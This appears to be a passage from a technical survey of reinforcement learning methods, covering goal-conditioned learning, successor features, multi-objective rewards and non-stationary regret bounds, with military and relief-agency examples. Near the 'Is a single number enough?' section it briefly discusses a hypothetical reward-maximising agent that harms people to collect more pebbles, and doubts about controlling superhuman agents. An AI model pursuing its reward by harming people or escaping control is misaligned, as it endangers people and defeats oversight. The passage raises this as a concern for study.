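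*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) has the best results on the hardest tasks. Its method, DCRL, multiplies the reward of 1 for reaching the goal by γ for every step taken, so V(s, g) is γ raised to the number of steps. (The update rule for the corridor did not discount the last step.) Going from cell 0 to cell 4 takes four steps, so its value is 0.9⁴, or 0.656. This equals the value of reaching cell 2 multiplied by the value of going on from there, 0.81 × 0.81. DCRL repeatedly halves each recorded stretch until only single steps remain, then learns the values of the short pieces first and multiplies them to get the values of longer ones. A route of 1,024 steps needs ten rounds of doubling, whereas passing values back one step at a time needs more than a thousand successive updates, each of which can add to the error. A second training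 objective joins pieces of different recordings into shorter routes.

The table gives success rates in per cent. SHARSA, the best earlier method on average, is hierarchical, meaning it breaks a task into subgoals.

| Task | Contrastive RL | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 62 | 42 | 93 |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 5 | 1 | 90 | 100 |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 6 | 0 | 55 | 87 |
| Arranging four cubes | 22 | 74 | 37 |
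| Arranging eight cubes | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 17 | 55 | 64 |

DCRL needs to learn the short stretches before the long ones. When Jeon and Lee reversed this order, success in the giant maze fell from 93% to 18%. DCRL also assumes that an action always has the same effect in a given state. If the effect is partly random, the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages, so the multiplication no longer works.

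### New rewards from old experience

Some aims are easier to state as a reward than as a place to reach. Successor features prepare an agent for a whole family of rewards at once. The designer describes each state by a list of features, φ, and assumes that every reward in the family is a weighted sum of them, φ·w. For a given policy, the successor features ψ(s, a) are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Since the weights are constant, they can be taken outside the sum:

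Q(s, a) = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …] = ψ(s, a)·w

Suppose an army has learned two policies, and the features are ground gained and soldiers lost. An all-out advance has expected totals of 10 and 4, and a cautious probe has totals of 6 and 1. With weights of 1 and −1, the advance is worth 6 and the probe 5. If the government then decides that losses matter twice as much, the weights become 1 and −2, the advance is worth 2 and the probe 4. The army can switch to the probe without any further training. (Where the weights over conflicting objectives should come from is a different problem.)

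The agent gets the exact value of its existing policies under the new reward, but the best policy for that reward may be one it has never learned. It also cannot respond to a concern that the features leave out. If the government starts to care about refugees and ψ does not count them, no choice of weights will help. ψ also depends on the environment's dynamics. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, note that most earlier work kept the dynamics fixed and changed only the weights. In their tests, where floors became slippery or robots changed mass, the agent had to keep relearning the successor features themselves.

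Other researchers aim to prepare an agent for rewards that nobody has specified yet. Forward–backward methods use broad, reward-free data to learn which parts of the environment different policies would visit. Once someone supplies a reward, they match a policy to it. Zhang (2026) similarly argues in *Reinforcement Learning without Explicit Rewards* that an agent should first explore widely with no set goal, then receive a small amount of training for a particular goal.

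A more modest approach starts from one main reward and prepares the agent for variations on it. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) applies the idea behind hindsight replay to rewards. The agent pursues only the main reward while acting, but it stores that reward's components separately, such as speed, posture and energy use. During training, it draws old steps from memory and recalculates their rewards. About half the time it uses the main reward. Otherwise it multiplies each component's weight by a random factor between ¼ and 4, or uses the reward of a related task, such as standing for an agent that has to run. The policy and the value function both take the current reward specification as an input.

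Training on extra rewards was mainly meant to improve performance on the original task, and it did so by around 10% on 23 simulated control tasks. On four tasks with a simulated dog, where the agents also trained on one another's rewards, they needed less than half as much experience to reach the same performance. Rewards that differed more from the main one tended to help more. The extra training gave no benefit when the network was small, and performance got worse when the agent was not told which reward applied.

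Nauman and colleagues also changed the reward after training, for example by rewarding a simulated cheetah for running at a different speed. Their agent scored an average of 0.58 on these alternative objectives, compared with 0.26 for an agent trained only on the main reward. Agents trained directly on the alternative objectives did only slightly better, with three times as much experience. But their agent's performance declined as the new objective differed more from the original, since it had little relevant experience. In a separate comparison limited to 500,000 steps, a forward–backward method and a version of successor features both did much worse than their agent, although researchers usually give forward–backward methods far more data.

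An agent can follow a changed objective without retraining if the change is moderate and the designer has already listed the objective's components. A government that wants to fight the same war with fewer casualties might meet these conditions, but one that wants to stop fighting and rebuild the country probably doesn't.

### What a general agent must know

An agent that can pursue many goals must know something that does not depend on any one of them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, made this precise. A world model here is an estimate of the probability P that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Their theorem says that anyone who can query a sufficiently competent goal-conditioned agent can work out such a model from its choices alone. It makes these assumptions:

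- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, sees the state in full, and faces probabilities that never change.
- The agent always makes the same choice when it has the same history and goal.
- Goals consist of conditions such as "reach this state eventually" or "be in this state at the next step". They can form sequences of up to n conditions, and "or" can join alternative sequences.
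- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

The estimate P̂ then satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. The error is at most 0.07 for sequences of 101 conditions and 0.02 for sequences of 1,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best agent on sequences of 1,001 conditions must encode P to within 0.07.

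The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a river crossing succeeds with an unknown probability. The questioner asks the agent to make 100 attempts and achieve either "at most k successes" or "more than k successes", and the agent's first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome. If it switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 70, the probability of success must be close to 0.7. The questioner doesn't need to look inside the agent or know how it was trained.

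Agents that care only about the next step are an exception, because Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for all next-step goals and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, to less general agents and to agents that randomise, although the model recovered from randomised choices is less accurate.

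The theorem can be used on both sides of the debate about win conditions. A good world model is enough, in principle, to plan for any well-defined objective, including one nobody thought of during training. An agent that learned such a model while pursuing a thousand goals would keep most of its knowledge when its goal changed. But the theorem also implies that no agent can be broadly competent over long sequences in an environment it cannot learn to predict. Wars and political crises may be such environments. The bound is also weakest, in relative terms, for rare events, so an agent could meet the theorem's standard without knowing how likely a mutiny or a coup is.

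### Goals that a program cannot check

All of these methods need someone to describe the goal or reward in a form the agent can take as input, and most also need a way to recognise success. Andrychowicz and colleagues say that it is usually easy to name a goal that a given state satisfies. That is true of a box on a table, and a program can tell from a map whether an army holds a bridge, but not whether a peace will last. In OGBench a goal is a complete state of the simulator, so saying that a road should be clear would mean specifying the position of every truck. Contrastive learning removes the need to write a reward, but its goals are still states that an agent could recognise on arrival.

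Most of the evidence comes from mazes, robot arms and walking robots, where the agent has no opponent. An exception is XLand, a large collection of generated games in which DeepMind's agents also received their goals as inputs. The other experiments show that a reward-driven learner doesn't need a single fixed goal, but they hardly test its strategic skill.

An opponent can also violate the assumptions behind these methods. The world-model theorem assumes that the environment's probabilities never change, but an enemy who learns from experience changes them. Hindsight replay assumes that the environment would have responded in the same way if the agent had been pursuing another goal. Suppose an enemy discovers the agent's plan to capture a bridge and moves its troops there, leaving a nearby road undefended. The agent's attack on the bridge fails, but some of its units end up in control of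 the road. If the agent stores this episode again as a successful attempt to take the road, it learns that the road is easy to take. But an enemy that had discovered a plan to take the road would have defended it.

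## Several objectives at once

The agents in the last section could pursue many goals, but only one at a time. Often several goals matter at once and conflict. Suppose a relief agency supplies two besieged towns, one in the north and one in the south. Each week it can send all its lorries north, send them all south, or split them. A full convoy delivers 10 tonnes of food. Splitting the lorries also splits their escort, so fewer get through and each town receives 4 tonnes.

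Multi-objective reinforcement learning describes such a task with a vector reward, a list with one number for each objective. The agent adds up the rewards for each objective separately, so the return is also a list. If each week is an episode, the agency's three policies have returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).

Two lists of returns, unlike two numbers, cannot always be ranked. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) sets out the usual way to compare them. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The split dominates a careless version of itself that returns (3, 4), but none of the agency's three policies dominates another. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, so here it contains all three.

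### Why a weighted sum misses the compromise

The simplest way to choose from the front is linear scalarisation, which gives each objective a weight and adds up the weighted results. If the north has weight w and the south 1 − w, a policy that delivers (n, s) scores wn + (1 − w)s. An ordinary algorithm can then maximise that score.

| Policy | Return | Score at 0.7 and 0.3 | Score at 0.5 and 0.5 | Smaller delivery |
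|---|---|---|---|---|
| All north | (10, 0) | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| All south | (0, 10) | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Split | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No choice of weights selects the split policy. It scores 4 for every w, while the other two policies score 10w and 10(1 − w). Those two scores add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. If the split policy returned (6, 6) instead of (4, 4), it would score highest for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

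Roijers and colleagues call the set of policies that are best under some weighting the convex hull. It can be much smaller than the Pareto front. In their example, a mining company prefers a site with a little of two minerals to richer sites with only one, because it wants to keep two clients happy. The preference is reasonable, but no pair of mineral prices would make that site worth the most.

The gap closes if the agency may mix its policies. Going north and south in alternate weeks, or tossing a coin each week, delivers (5, 5) on average, which dominates (4, 4). *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) justifies weighted sums with a general version of this result, which is that every point on the front is best for some weights if policies may randomise. But the even mixture is best only at equal weights, where always going north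 also scores 5, so maximising the weighted sum does not favour the mixture. Randomising can also be unacceptable. Roijers and colleagues doubt that a doctor should toss a coin to choose a treatment.

### Utility of the average and average of the utility

Suppose the agency judges a week by the worse-fed town, so its utility u is the smaller of the two deliveries. The split has a utility of 4 and each extreme has a utility of 0. Alternating between the extremes gives each town an average of 5 tonnes. Although the smaller average delivery is then higher than the split's utility of 4, one town receives nothing each week, so the utility of every week is 0.

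Both assessments are correct, but they use different criteria. If G is the list of returns from an episode and E is the average over episodes, the two criteria are:

- Utility of the average, u(E[G]), also known as the scalarised expected return. Alternating scores 5 and the split scores 4.
- Average of the utility, E[u(G)], also known as the expected scalarised return. Alternating scores 0 and the split scores 4.

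If the towns can store food, deliveries accumulate, so the sensible criterion is the utility of the average. If the food spoils within days, it is the average of the utility. Roijers and colleagues make the same distinction for medicine: each patient has an illness once and gains nothing from a policy that works well on average across patients. They knew of no research on multi-objective Markov decision processes that used the average of the utility. Seven years later, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) still described the utility of the average as the more common choice in the field, whereas game theorists mostly use the average of the utility. A war is more like an illness than a weekly delivery, since a government can't offset a defeat in one war with victories in a hundred others.

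The average of the utility is harder to learn because standard algorithms build up values one step at a time, and this utility isn't a sum over steps. Suppose the agency sends two convoys in a week, and the second can deliver either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If the first delivered (3, 3), then (4, 4) is better, because it brings the totals to (7, 7), with a utility of 7, while (0, 5) brings them to (3, 8), with a utility of 3. If the first delivered (5, 0), then (0, 5) is better, because it brings the totals to (5, 5), with a utility of 5, while (4, 4) brings them to (9, 4), with a utility of 4. An agent can learn to choose correctly if its state includes the running totals, but it then has many more states to learn about.

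If the state includes those totals, an ordinary reward can express the average of the utility. No fixed reward can express the utility of the average here, because that objective violates the independence axiom, as do limits on average losses.

Other forms of scalarisation can select a compromise directly. The weighted Chebyshev method sets an ideal value for each objective and minimises a policy's largest weighted shortfall from those values. With an ideal of (10, 10) and equal weights, the largest shortfall is 5 for each extreme and 3 for the split, so the method selects the split. In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a learning algorithm on this idea and bounded how much data it needs. Halving the permitted error takes roughly four times as many samples. The guarantee covers only Pareto-stationary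 policies, which no small adjustment can improve on every objective at once, so a substantially different policy may be better.

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the weighted sum but searches for the weights that maximise the smallest average return, which are the weights at which the best achievable weighted sum is lowest. For the agency, both weights are 0.5 and the best weighted sum is 5, which is also what each town receives on average if the agency alternates.

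### One network for every weighting

Often nobody knows the weights when training starts. Roijers and colleagues describe a transport authority that wants short journeys and little pollution, and pays for pollution at a price that changes daily. It may be unable to compute a new plan every morning, but it can prepare a set of policies and pick one once it knows the price. In other cases nobody can state the weights, especially if a committee or a legislature has to agree on them. People usually find it easier to choose among real alternatives than to say in the abstract how much of one good they would give up for another.

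Early methods trained a separate policy for each weighting. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, instead trained one network that takes the weights as an input, much as a goal-conditioned policy takes a goal. For each state, action and list of weights w, the network estimates a list of returns, Q(s, a, w). Training works as follows:

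1. At the start of an episode, the program draws random weights. The agent usually takes the action with the highest weighted return, w·Q(s, a, w), and sometimes a random one.
2. The program stores each step with its full vector reward, but without the weights.
3. As in hindsight experience replay, the program later draws old steps from memory and pairs each one with a batch of new random weights.
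4. For each pair, the target is the vector reward plus the discounted returns from the next state. The program looks for the best continuation among all actions, and also among the policies the network has learned for the other weights in the batch.

The search across weightings in the last step was the main innovation. Suppose the network has learned to go north when north has a weight of 0.9, but still goes south at 0.6, where going south is worth 4 and going north is worth 6. The update finds the northern policy learned at 0.9 and uses its returns as the target at 0.6, so the agent doesn't have to rediscover it.

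After training, a user enters the weights and the network acts on them immediately. On a version of the video game *Super Mario Bros.* with five objectives, including progress, coins and survival, the method averaged a weighted score of 321, compared with 163 for the same kind of network without the search across weightings. The gain was smaller in a restaurant-booking dialogue, which required balancing success against brevity, where the method scored 2.65 compared with 2.38.

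The network could also infer weights it had not been given. The experimenters gave it only a single reward on a new task and let it search for the weights that earned the most reward. In a task with six objectives, of which only one counted, it usually put at least three quarters of the weight on the right one after 15 episodes. It did worse in *Super Mario*, where the right objective had the largest weight in only three of five variants after 100 episodes. When only defeating enemies counted, for example, the network gave coins a weight of 0.39 and enemies 0.23. Objectives that tend to rise together are hard to tell apart from results alone.

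The method handles only weighted sums, so it could never produce the relief agency's split. In one test environment, a submarine trades time against treasure. The front there normally includes solutions that no weighting makes best, but Yang, Sun and Narasimhan adjusted the environment so that every solution was best under some weighting.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Chen and colleagues started from forward–backward methods, which prepare an agent for rewards nobody has specified yet. One network, B, turns each state into a list of numbers. When someone specifies a reward, the program multiplies each stored state's list by that state's reward and averages the results into a list z that represents the reward. A second network, F, estimates what will follow each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z.

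The original forward–backward method did badly on multi-objective tasks because it was trained on random values of z, most of which represented rewards unlike any that people would want. Chen and colleagues instead computed z from random weightings of the actual objectives, using small random samples of experience to keep the training tasks varied. In simulated robot tasks with two to five objectives and 3 million steps of training, their method performed best or nearly best on every task. Each competing method matched or beat it on fewer than half of the weightings.

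The new method also needed few weightings of the objectives during training. When agents trained only on each objective alone and on equal weights, the two strongest rivals did clearly worse, while the new method's performance hardly changed. After learning to control a hopping robot with two objectives, it also handled versions with three and four, which added terms such as jump height, without retraining. This works because the reward affects the agent only through z, and the method can compute z for any reward formula that it can apply to stored experience.

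Researchers often measure a whole set of policies by its hypervolume, which is the area (or volume, with more than two objectives) between a reference point and the returns that the policies achieve. Measured from (0, 0), the relief agency's three policies have a hypervolume of 16. All of it comes from the split, because each extreme gives a rectangle with sides of 10 and 0, which has no area. A weighted sum can find only the two extremes, so the set it finds has a hypervolume of 0.

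Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, used this measure in November to test a policy trained entirely on recordings. The recordings came from 1.8 million demonstrations of six simulated robot tasks, and the team removed 30% of them to leave gaps in the range of weightings. In 36 comparisons with earlier work, the new policy's hypervolume was larger in 30, equal in three and smaller in three. The median gain was only 0.98%, but the policies were spread more evenly along the front, and a measure of the gaps between them improved by a median of 29%. After training on five tasks, the policy also adapted to the sixth within 1,000 training updates. The team says it can't yet tell whether knowledge of trade-offs helped with the new task or just general experience of moving robots.

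Other work lets designers decide on trade-offs after policies have been trained for each objective separately. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, 2026) combines the value estimates and stored experience of agents that each trained on one objective, and uses them to train new policies that balance the objectives. Similarly, *Projection Optimization* (2025) trains a language model policy for each objective, then combines the policies by multiplying the probabilities they give to a response, each raised to the power of its objective's weight.

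Little of this research involves opponents. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents together, but they all cooperate, and each of its four tasks has only two or three agents.

### Is a single number enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) presents the hypothesis that all the abilities associated with intelligence can arise from maximising a reward in a rich environment. This differs from the reward hypothesis, which is about the goals a reward can express. In one example, an agent earns 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually found a company. The paper assumes that the reward is a single number and treats learning with several objectives as a special case.

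In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that the reward should be a vector. They argue first that weighted sums leave gaps and that no single number can represent goals with absolute priorities. The relief agency example confirms the point about weighted sums. But a single reward need not be a weighted sum. If the state includes running totals, the reward can equal the change in the smaller delivery. Absolute priorities are an exception. Even so, the argument counts mainly against the reward hypothesis, because an agent could become intelligent by collecting pebbles even if no reward could express some other goal.

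Their argument from changing goals is stronger. At equal weights, a full convoy earns 5 whether it goes north or south. If the agency later cares only about the north, an agent that saw only the combined reward of 5 has no basis for a new choice, while an agent that saw (10, 0) and (0, 10) can switch immediately. Silver and colleagues could answer that their agent also observes the world and might have learned where the lorries went. That would help, but someone would still have to tell the agent which objective now matters, which is easier if it has recorded the reward for each objective separately. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) also reports experiments in which single rewards were too limited for agents that had to cope with new environments.

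Each side says its own approach is the general one. Silver and colleagues argue that solving the general problem of maximising reward also solves the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is a vector of length one, so methods for vectors also work for single rewards. That is true of the algorithms, but a vector alone doesn't tell an agent what to do. A person or a formula has to rank the options at some point, and Roijers and colleagues, who include Vamplew, base their whole survey on the premise that this ranking happens before any policy is used.

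Biological evidence doesn't settle whether an intelligent agent needs several rewards. Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, and that neuroscientists have found no universal reward signal in the brain. But many drives are compatible with a single reward if the state includes context such as hunger. Vamplew and colleagues also accept that evolution produced these drives while optimising only reproductive fitness, which suggests that several rewards are a good way to build an intelligent agent.

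A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Every finite game with single-number payoffs has one, but a game with vector payoffs may not, even when everyone knows how the players value each objective. An equilibrium is still guaranteed in a finite game if the players care about their average utility, because each outcome is then worth a single number to each player. The guarantee can fail if they care about the utility of their average results.

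Vamplew and colleagues also consider the pebble collector dangerous, because nothing in its reward would stop it from harming people to get more pebbles. They want agents to report the trade-offs behind their decisions, so that people can review them and adjust the weights. In their example, a parrot escapes in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system with separate objectives could detect that the right trade-off is unknown, and ask someone or shut down. But if the designers never listed animal safety as an objective, the system would give the parrot's safety no weight, just as the pebble collector gives none to people's safety. Vamplew and colleagues also say that their approach can't guarantee control of an agent with superhuman abilities.

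The two sides disagree about the form of the reward, but neither thinks that intelligence requires a fixed rule for who has won. The case for vector rewards is most convincing as engineering advice, because separate objectives are easier to specify, inspect and change.

### Who sets the weights

With a vector reward, the relief agency can train before it decides how much each town matters, and its director can see what each policy delivers before choosing one. If the two town councils choose instead, each will prefer a full convoy for itself. The front doesn't resolve their disagreement, because it only excludes policies that both councils could improve on.

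Training for every possible trade-off also gets harder as the number of objectives grows. Yang, Sun and colleagues point out that sampling 100 points along each of n objectives gives 100ⁿ combinations. That is 10,000 for two objectives, but for ten, which a government at war could easily have, it is 10²⁰.

The list of objectives must usually be complete before training because, as with successor features, no choice of weights can account for a concern missing from it. The hopping robot is only a partial exception because its new objectives were formulas that a program could apply to states the robot had already visited.

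## Rewards that change over time

An agent that records each objective separately can adapt to a change of priorities at once if somebody gives it the new weights, but often nobody does. A commander may discover that the government's aims have shifted only because actions that used to earn praise now earn complaints. A program that learns from reward is in the same position when it still receives a number after every action but the rule that produces the number has changed.

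### Regret against a moving target

A non-stationary MDP is a sequence of MDPs, usually with the same states and actions, whose rewards or transition probabilities differ from one to the next. No single policy need be best throughout, so researchers compare the agent with the best policy for each moment. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, define dynamic regret as the agent's total shortfall over all episodes m:

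Dynamic regret = Σ (V*ₘ − Vₘ)

Here V*ₘ is the expected return of the best policy for episode m, and Vₘ is the agent's expected return. Static regret, the older measure, compares the agent with one policy for the whole period.

The simplest case has two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and the rewards swap every L steps. A learner that always takes the first action gets an average reward of ½ per step. No other fixed choice does better, so its static regret is about zero. Its dynamic regret is ½ per step, because always taking the better action would give a reward of 1 per step.

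Suppose a learner needs k steps to notice each swap and change its action. It loses k points every L steps, an average of k/L per step. If k is 5 and L is 100, it loses about 500 points in the first 10,000 steps and 50,000 in the first million, so more practice doesn't reduce the average loss of 5%. The average loss approaches zero only if the swaps keep getting rarer. If the gaps between swaps are 100, 200, 300 steps and so on, the learner loses 50 points over the first ten gaps (0.9% of 5,500 steps) and 500 points over the first hundred (0.1% of 505,000 steps).

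A learner that knew the rewards were always 1 and 0 would detect the swap in one step, because a single 0 would reveal it. Detection takes longer if the rewards are noisy, or if the change affects an action the learner isn't using. If the first action keeps giving 1 while the second rises from 0 to 2, the learner sees no difference until it tries the second action again. Zhang (2026) points out in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* that less noise makes rewards easier to estimate in bandits (tasks with only one state), but the learner still has to keep checking the actions it has stopped using.

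The variation budget, Δ, measures how much the task changes in total. In its simplest form it adds up the largest change in any reward from one episode to the next:

Δ = Σ max |rₘ₊₁(s, a) − rₘ(s, a)|

A similar sum covers the transition probabilities. Each swap in the two-action game adds 1, so after T steps Δ is about T/L.

### What the bounds imply

Let N be the number of stretches during which nothing changes. In most settings, according to Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, the best dynamic regret that any algorithm can guarantee is the smaller of

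√(NT)  and  ∛(ΔT²) + √T

leaving out constants and logarithms. Dividing the main terms by T gives an average loss of √(N/T) or ∛(Δ/T). Both shrink to zero only if change becomes rarer or smaller relative to the time that has passed. To halve the guaranteed average loss, the number of changes per step must fall to a quarter, or the variation per step to an eighth.

*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* sketches why no algorithm can beat the cube root. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) treats a more general bandit, but the argument also works for two actions:

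1. Nature divides the T steps into blocks of b steps and starts a new problem in each. One action is better than the other by about 1/√b.
2. Detecting such a small difference takes about b observations, so the block ends just as the learner could have found the better action. It loses about 1/√b on each of b steps, or √b per block.
3. There are T/b blocks, so the total loss is about T/√b. Shorter blocks do more damage, but each new block changes the payoffs by about 1/√b, so all of them together use up a variation of T/b^1.5.
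4. If that must equal Δ, then b is (T/Δ)^⅔ and the loss is ∛(ΔT²).

Mao and colleagues proved the first lower bound of this kind for tasks with many states. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm's regret is only ∛H times this bound, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

*The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) notes that no bound on dynamic regret is possible without some limit on how the task changes. If a coin toss before each step decides which of two actions gives a reward of 1, every learner averages ½ per step, while a player who saw the coin would get 1. Gerogiannis and colleagues point out that even under slow change, if it never dies down, the best achievable regret grows in proportion to time, so the average loss does not vanish.

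This result doesn't support the strong claim that reward-driven learners need a fixed win condition, even though political aims probably never stop changing. A permanent loss can be small. The learner that loses 5% forever still makes the right choice 95% of the time. Dynamic regret is also a very high standard, because it compares the learner with a policy that responds to each change the moment it happens, which no human commander does.

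### Forgetting, restarting and detecting

Old experience helps an agent estimate values accurately, but after a change some of it is wrong. The simplest remedy is to forget, either with a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent data, or with discounting, which gives older data less weight. Even then, in tasks with many states, data from slightly different periods can combine into a model that fits none of them, in which some states look almost impossible to reach. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) shows that such errors can make regret much worse, and deals with them by making the agent more optimistic than its recent data justifies.

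Another remedy is to restart on a schedule, as Mao and colleagues' algorithm RestartQ-UCB does. It divides training into periods and erases everything it has learned at the start of each. Within a period it runs ordinary Q-learning, with a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. Restarting too often wastes time on relearning, but restarting too rarely leaves the agent with outdated values. The best number of restarts is proportional to Δ^⅔ T^⅓, where Δ is the total amount the task changes and T is the length of training. If the task changes eight times as much in the same training time, the agent should restart four times as often. In simulations the algorithm collected about as much reward as a leading alternative, using 0.18% of the alternative's computing time.

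This schedule requires the designer to know Δ in advance, which would be difficult when planning for a war. A second version, Double-Restart Q-UCB, tries different restart frequencies and gradually favours those that have earned the most reward. Mao and colleagues proved that its regret has an extra term that grows as T^¾. At a million steps, T^⅔ is 10,000 and T^¾ is about 32,000, so not knowing the rate of change could increase regret considerably.

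An agent can also look for changes and react only when it finds one. In *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026) tested such an agent, MORPHIN, on a nine-by-nine grid where the goal moves to the opposite corner every 300 episodes. A statistical test compares each episode's total reward with the running average. When the test detects a change, the agent goes back to exploring at random but keeps its table of values. Its learning rate also rises whenever a result differs greatly from the agent's prediction.

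After the first move of the goal, MORPHIN needed an average of 136 episodes to settle on a new route, compared with 256 for standard Q-learning. After the next two moves it needed 175 and 168, while standard Q-learning never settled within the 300 episodes available. Even MORPHIN therefore took about half of the available episodes to settle, which means k was about half of L in the notation of the two-action game.

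MORPHIN also controlled a simulated traffic light. It detected an increase in congestion and recovered quickly, but missed a later fall in traffic because the resulting rewards were within the range it had already seen. The agents' performance still improved in the lighter traffic, but an agent that detects change only through its own rewards can miss a chance to do better.

### Doubts about methods that need no prior knowledge

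A prior-free method does not need to know how often or how much the task will change. The best known is MASTER, which Wei and Luo introduced in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) to adapt almost any standard algorithm to changing tasks. MASTER runs copies of the algorithm for different lengths of time, so that short runs can reveal recent changes and long runs can learn accurately. It restarts everything if a run earns much more than earlier optimistic estimates, or if rewards fall far short of predictions. In theory, its regret matches the best possible bounds.

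Those bounds leave out constants and logarithms, which matter here. Gerogiannis and colleagues proved in 2024 that neither of MASTER's tests can detect anything in a run of fewer than 1.24 billion steps. With two actions and the originally proposed settings, the minimum is 143 billion. Below about 400 trillion steps, the regret bound also exceeds the maximum possible regret, so it guarantees nothing. In simulations, MASTER behaved like an algorithm that restarts at random, and methods with a dedicated change detector consistently beat it.

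Two years later, the same team reported an error in MASTER's proof that they believe nobody can repair (*DARLING*; Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026). The proof assumes that an event has occurred, which changes the probability that MASTER schedules a given run, but then uses a different probability. Without that step, the regret bound is unproven.

Their own method, DARLING, checks for changes separately from learning. Most of the time it runs a standard algorithm. At regular intervals it inserts a probing episode, in which it acts at random and uses the results only to check for changes. For every combination of state, action and step, it tests whether the average reward or the chance of reaching each next state has shifted. If any test detects a shift, the algorithm discards what it has learned and starts again. The frequency of probing grows roughly in proportion to the square root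 of the number of restarts.

For tasks with S states, A actions, H steps per episode, N changes and T episodes, DARLING's regret grows as √(SAH³NT). Gerogiannis and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors. In ten simulated environments, each with 50,000 episodes and an average of up to 659 abrupt changes, DARLING obtained more reward than every algorithm it was compared with. It also performed well when the changes were gradual.

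DARLING doesn't need to know the rate of change, but its guarantee assumes that changes are far enough apart for the tests to work and that random actions reach every state reasonably often. The experiments broke these assumptions in almost every case, so good results do not seem to depend on them. Random actions are a bigger problem in a war than in a small simulated environment, because an army that acted at random would rarely reach a peace conference and one random attack could be a disaster.

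Other recent work suggests that some assumptions are necessary. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) presents a prior-free method for bandits, but its guarantee also holds only for detectable, well-separated changes. In October Zhang proved that not knowing the budget makes a learner perform worse. Suppose a learner checks an unused action once every 100 steps. Over 10,000 steps it makes 100 checks, which are wasted if nothing changes, and it discovers an improvement up to 100 steps late. Checking every 10 steps cuts the maximum delay to 10 steps but requires 1,000 checks. A learner that knows the budget can choose the right frequency. Zhang showed that a single policy that tries to match every learner that knows its budget incurs a penalty that grows at least as fast as the fourth root of T/A.

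### The current objective as a hidden part of the state

These bounds describe the worst case, in which the past doesn't help predict the next change. But many changes follow a pattern. If the payoffs in the two-action game swap every 100 steps, an agent that has learned the schedule can switch on time and lose no reward, even though Δ grows without limit.

More generally, a changing objective can become part of the state. Suppose a government alternates between two aims, and the chance that it changes its mind in any month is always the same. The state then consists of the military situation plus the current aim, and the reward is a fixed function of both. The task is an ordinary MDP again, except that the agent can't see one part of the state. It has to infer the current aim from what has happened so far. (Adding the shelling of the capital to the state had a similar effect in the earlier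 example of shifting war aims.)

The inference follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the right action now gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2; otherwise the reward is 0. The agent is 95% sure that the first action is right, tries it and gets 0. This result is four times as likely if the rewards have swapped, so the odds of a swap rise from 1:19 to 4:19, or 17%. A second 0 raises the probability to 46% and a third to 77%, so the agent should switch after the third (ignoring the small chance of another swap in the meantime).

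A network can learn to do this calculation without anyone programming it. In in-context reinforcement learning, designers train a network on many tasks and then freeze its weights. The network adapts to a new task using only its context, which is its recent history of observations, actions and rewards. One training method, algorithm distillation, teaches the network to continue records of another algorithm's gradual improvement. DeepMind's AdA, an agent trained on procedurally generated games, is another example of in-context reinforcement learning.

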